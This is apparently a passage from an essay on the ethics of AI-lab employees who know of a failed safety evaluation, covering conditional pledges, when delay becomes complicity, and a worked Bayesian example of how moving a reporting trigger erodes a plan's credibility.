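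A union ballot, which is also a kind of conditional commitment, reduces some of these problems. Votes are secret, an official body checks who may vote, and nothing changes unless enough people agree. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's London staff are seeking the right to refuse projects. If they win it, an employee there could limit their own contribution without breaking a contract.

A conditional pledge can also be a comfortable way to avoid committing to anything. Someone at DeepSeek who pledges to act only if 500 colleagues also sign will probably never have to act. So the pledge should say what the signer will do alone if too few people have signed by a certain date.

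### The evaluator today

The evaluator has the failed result and has told nobody. They have set no trigger or date for speaking up and kept no record, and nobody outside the company knows. On the first day, these gaps mean little. Turner's test about free help is more revealing, because asking the release team whether they have seen the result takes one message and uses up almost no goodwill. Wanting to save influence for month nine therefore can't explain why the evaluator hasn't sent that message.

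The evaluator isn't complicit so far, and they may reasonably take a day or two to check the setup. If they planned to wait nine months before telling anyone, their reason for waiting would already be an excuse. They can put off confronting the board until the larger decision, but only if the people deciding on this release know about the failure. If a manager doesn't pass the report on, the evaluator has to take it further before release day.

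### Just after the release

Suppose the evaluator instead said nothing for six weeks but wrote a careful plan. They would go to the board within a week of the new model's safeguard failing a test, and by the end of month six in any case. A friend outside the company has a copy of the plan. The company has now released the current model.

The plan does well on the trigger, the date and the outside person. But the evaluator is still complicit in the release, because they withheld a warning it was their job to give. A plan for the next model does not help people whom criminals attack with this one. The evaluator has also failed the test about free help for six weeks in a row, and their record of what they did in that time is empty.

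The employees should report the failure today. The company runs the model on its own servers and can still restrict it, so a warning would still be useful, and each further week of silence adds to their responsibility. If they had clearly reported the failure to the people in charge of the release and postponed only the larger dispute, their decision to wait would be reasonable and they would not be complicit.

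### When the company decides on the larger deployment

The evaluator didn't report it. In month four their shares vested. In month six the new model's safeguard failed a test, which was the trigger. They told their friend they would wait for the deployment meeting in month nine, because the new head of safety seemed sympathetic. The meeting is now a week away. The evaluator is wondering whether to wait again, because the head of safety has hinted that they might lead testing for the next model.

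There can be good reasons to move a trigger. If the company had postponed the deployment by two months before anything failed, the evaluator could have moved the date by the same amount. A change is reasonable if the employee makes it before the trigger occurs and for a reason they would have accepted when they wrote the plan, the reviewer agrees, and there is still time to affect the decision. The evaluator moved their trigger after it had occurred, and told the friend about the change instead of asking for agreement.

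Suppose the friend was initially 70 per cent confident that the plan was sincere, and thinks that sincere people move a trigger in this way 20 per cent of the time and people deceiving themselves do so 80 per cent of the time. One move lowers the friend's confidence to about 37 per cent (0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8)), and a second would lower it to about 13 per cent. The percentages are guesses, but on any similar figures a friend who accepts the first delay has good reason to refuse the next.

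The plan stopped justifying the evaluator's silence in month six. Since then they have known about two failed safeguards and told nobody, which is what Luban means by holding your fire forever. If the board approves the deployment without hearing about either failure, the evaluator will be complicit in it, however sincerely they meant to speak. They can still prevent that by giving the directors both results before the meeting. If the directors then approve the deployment anyway, they are responsible for that decision, but the evaluator would still have to answer for the first release and for letting the company spend three more months building on a safeguard that the evaluator knew had failed.
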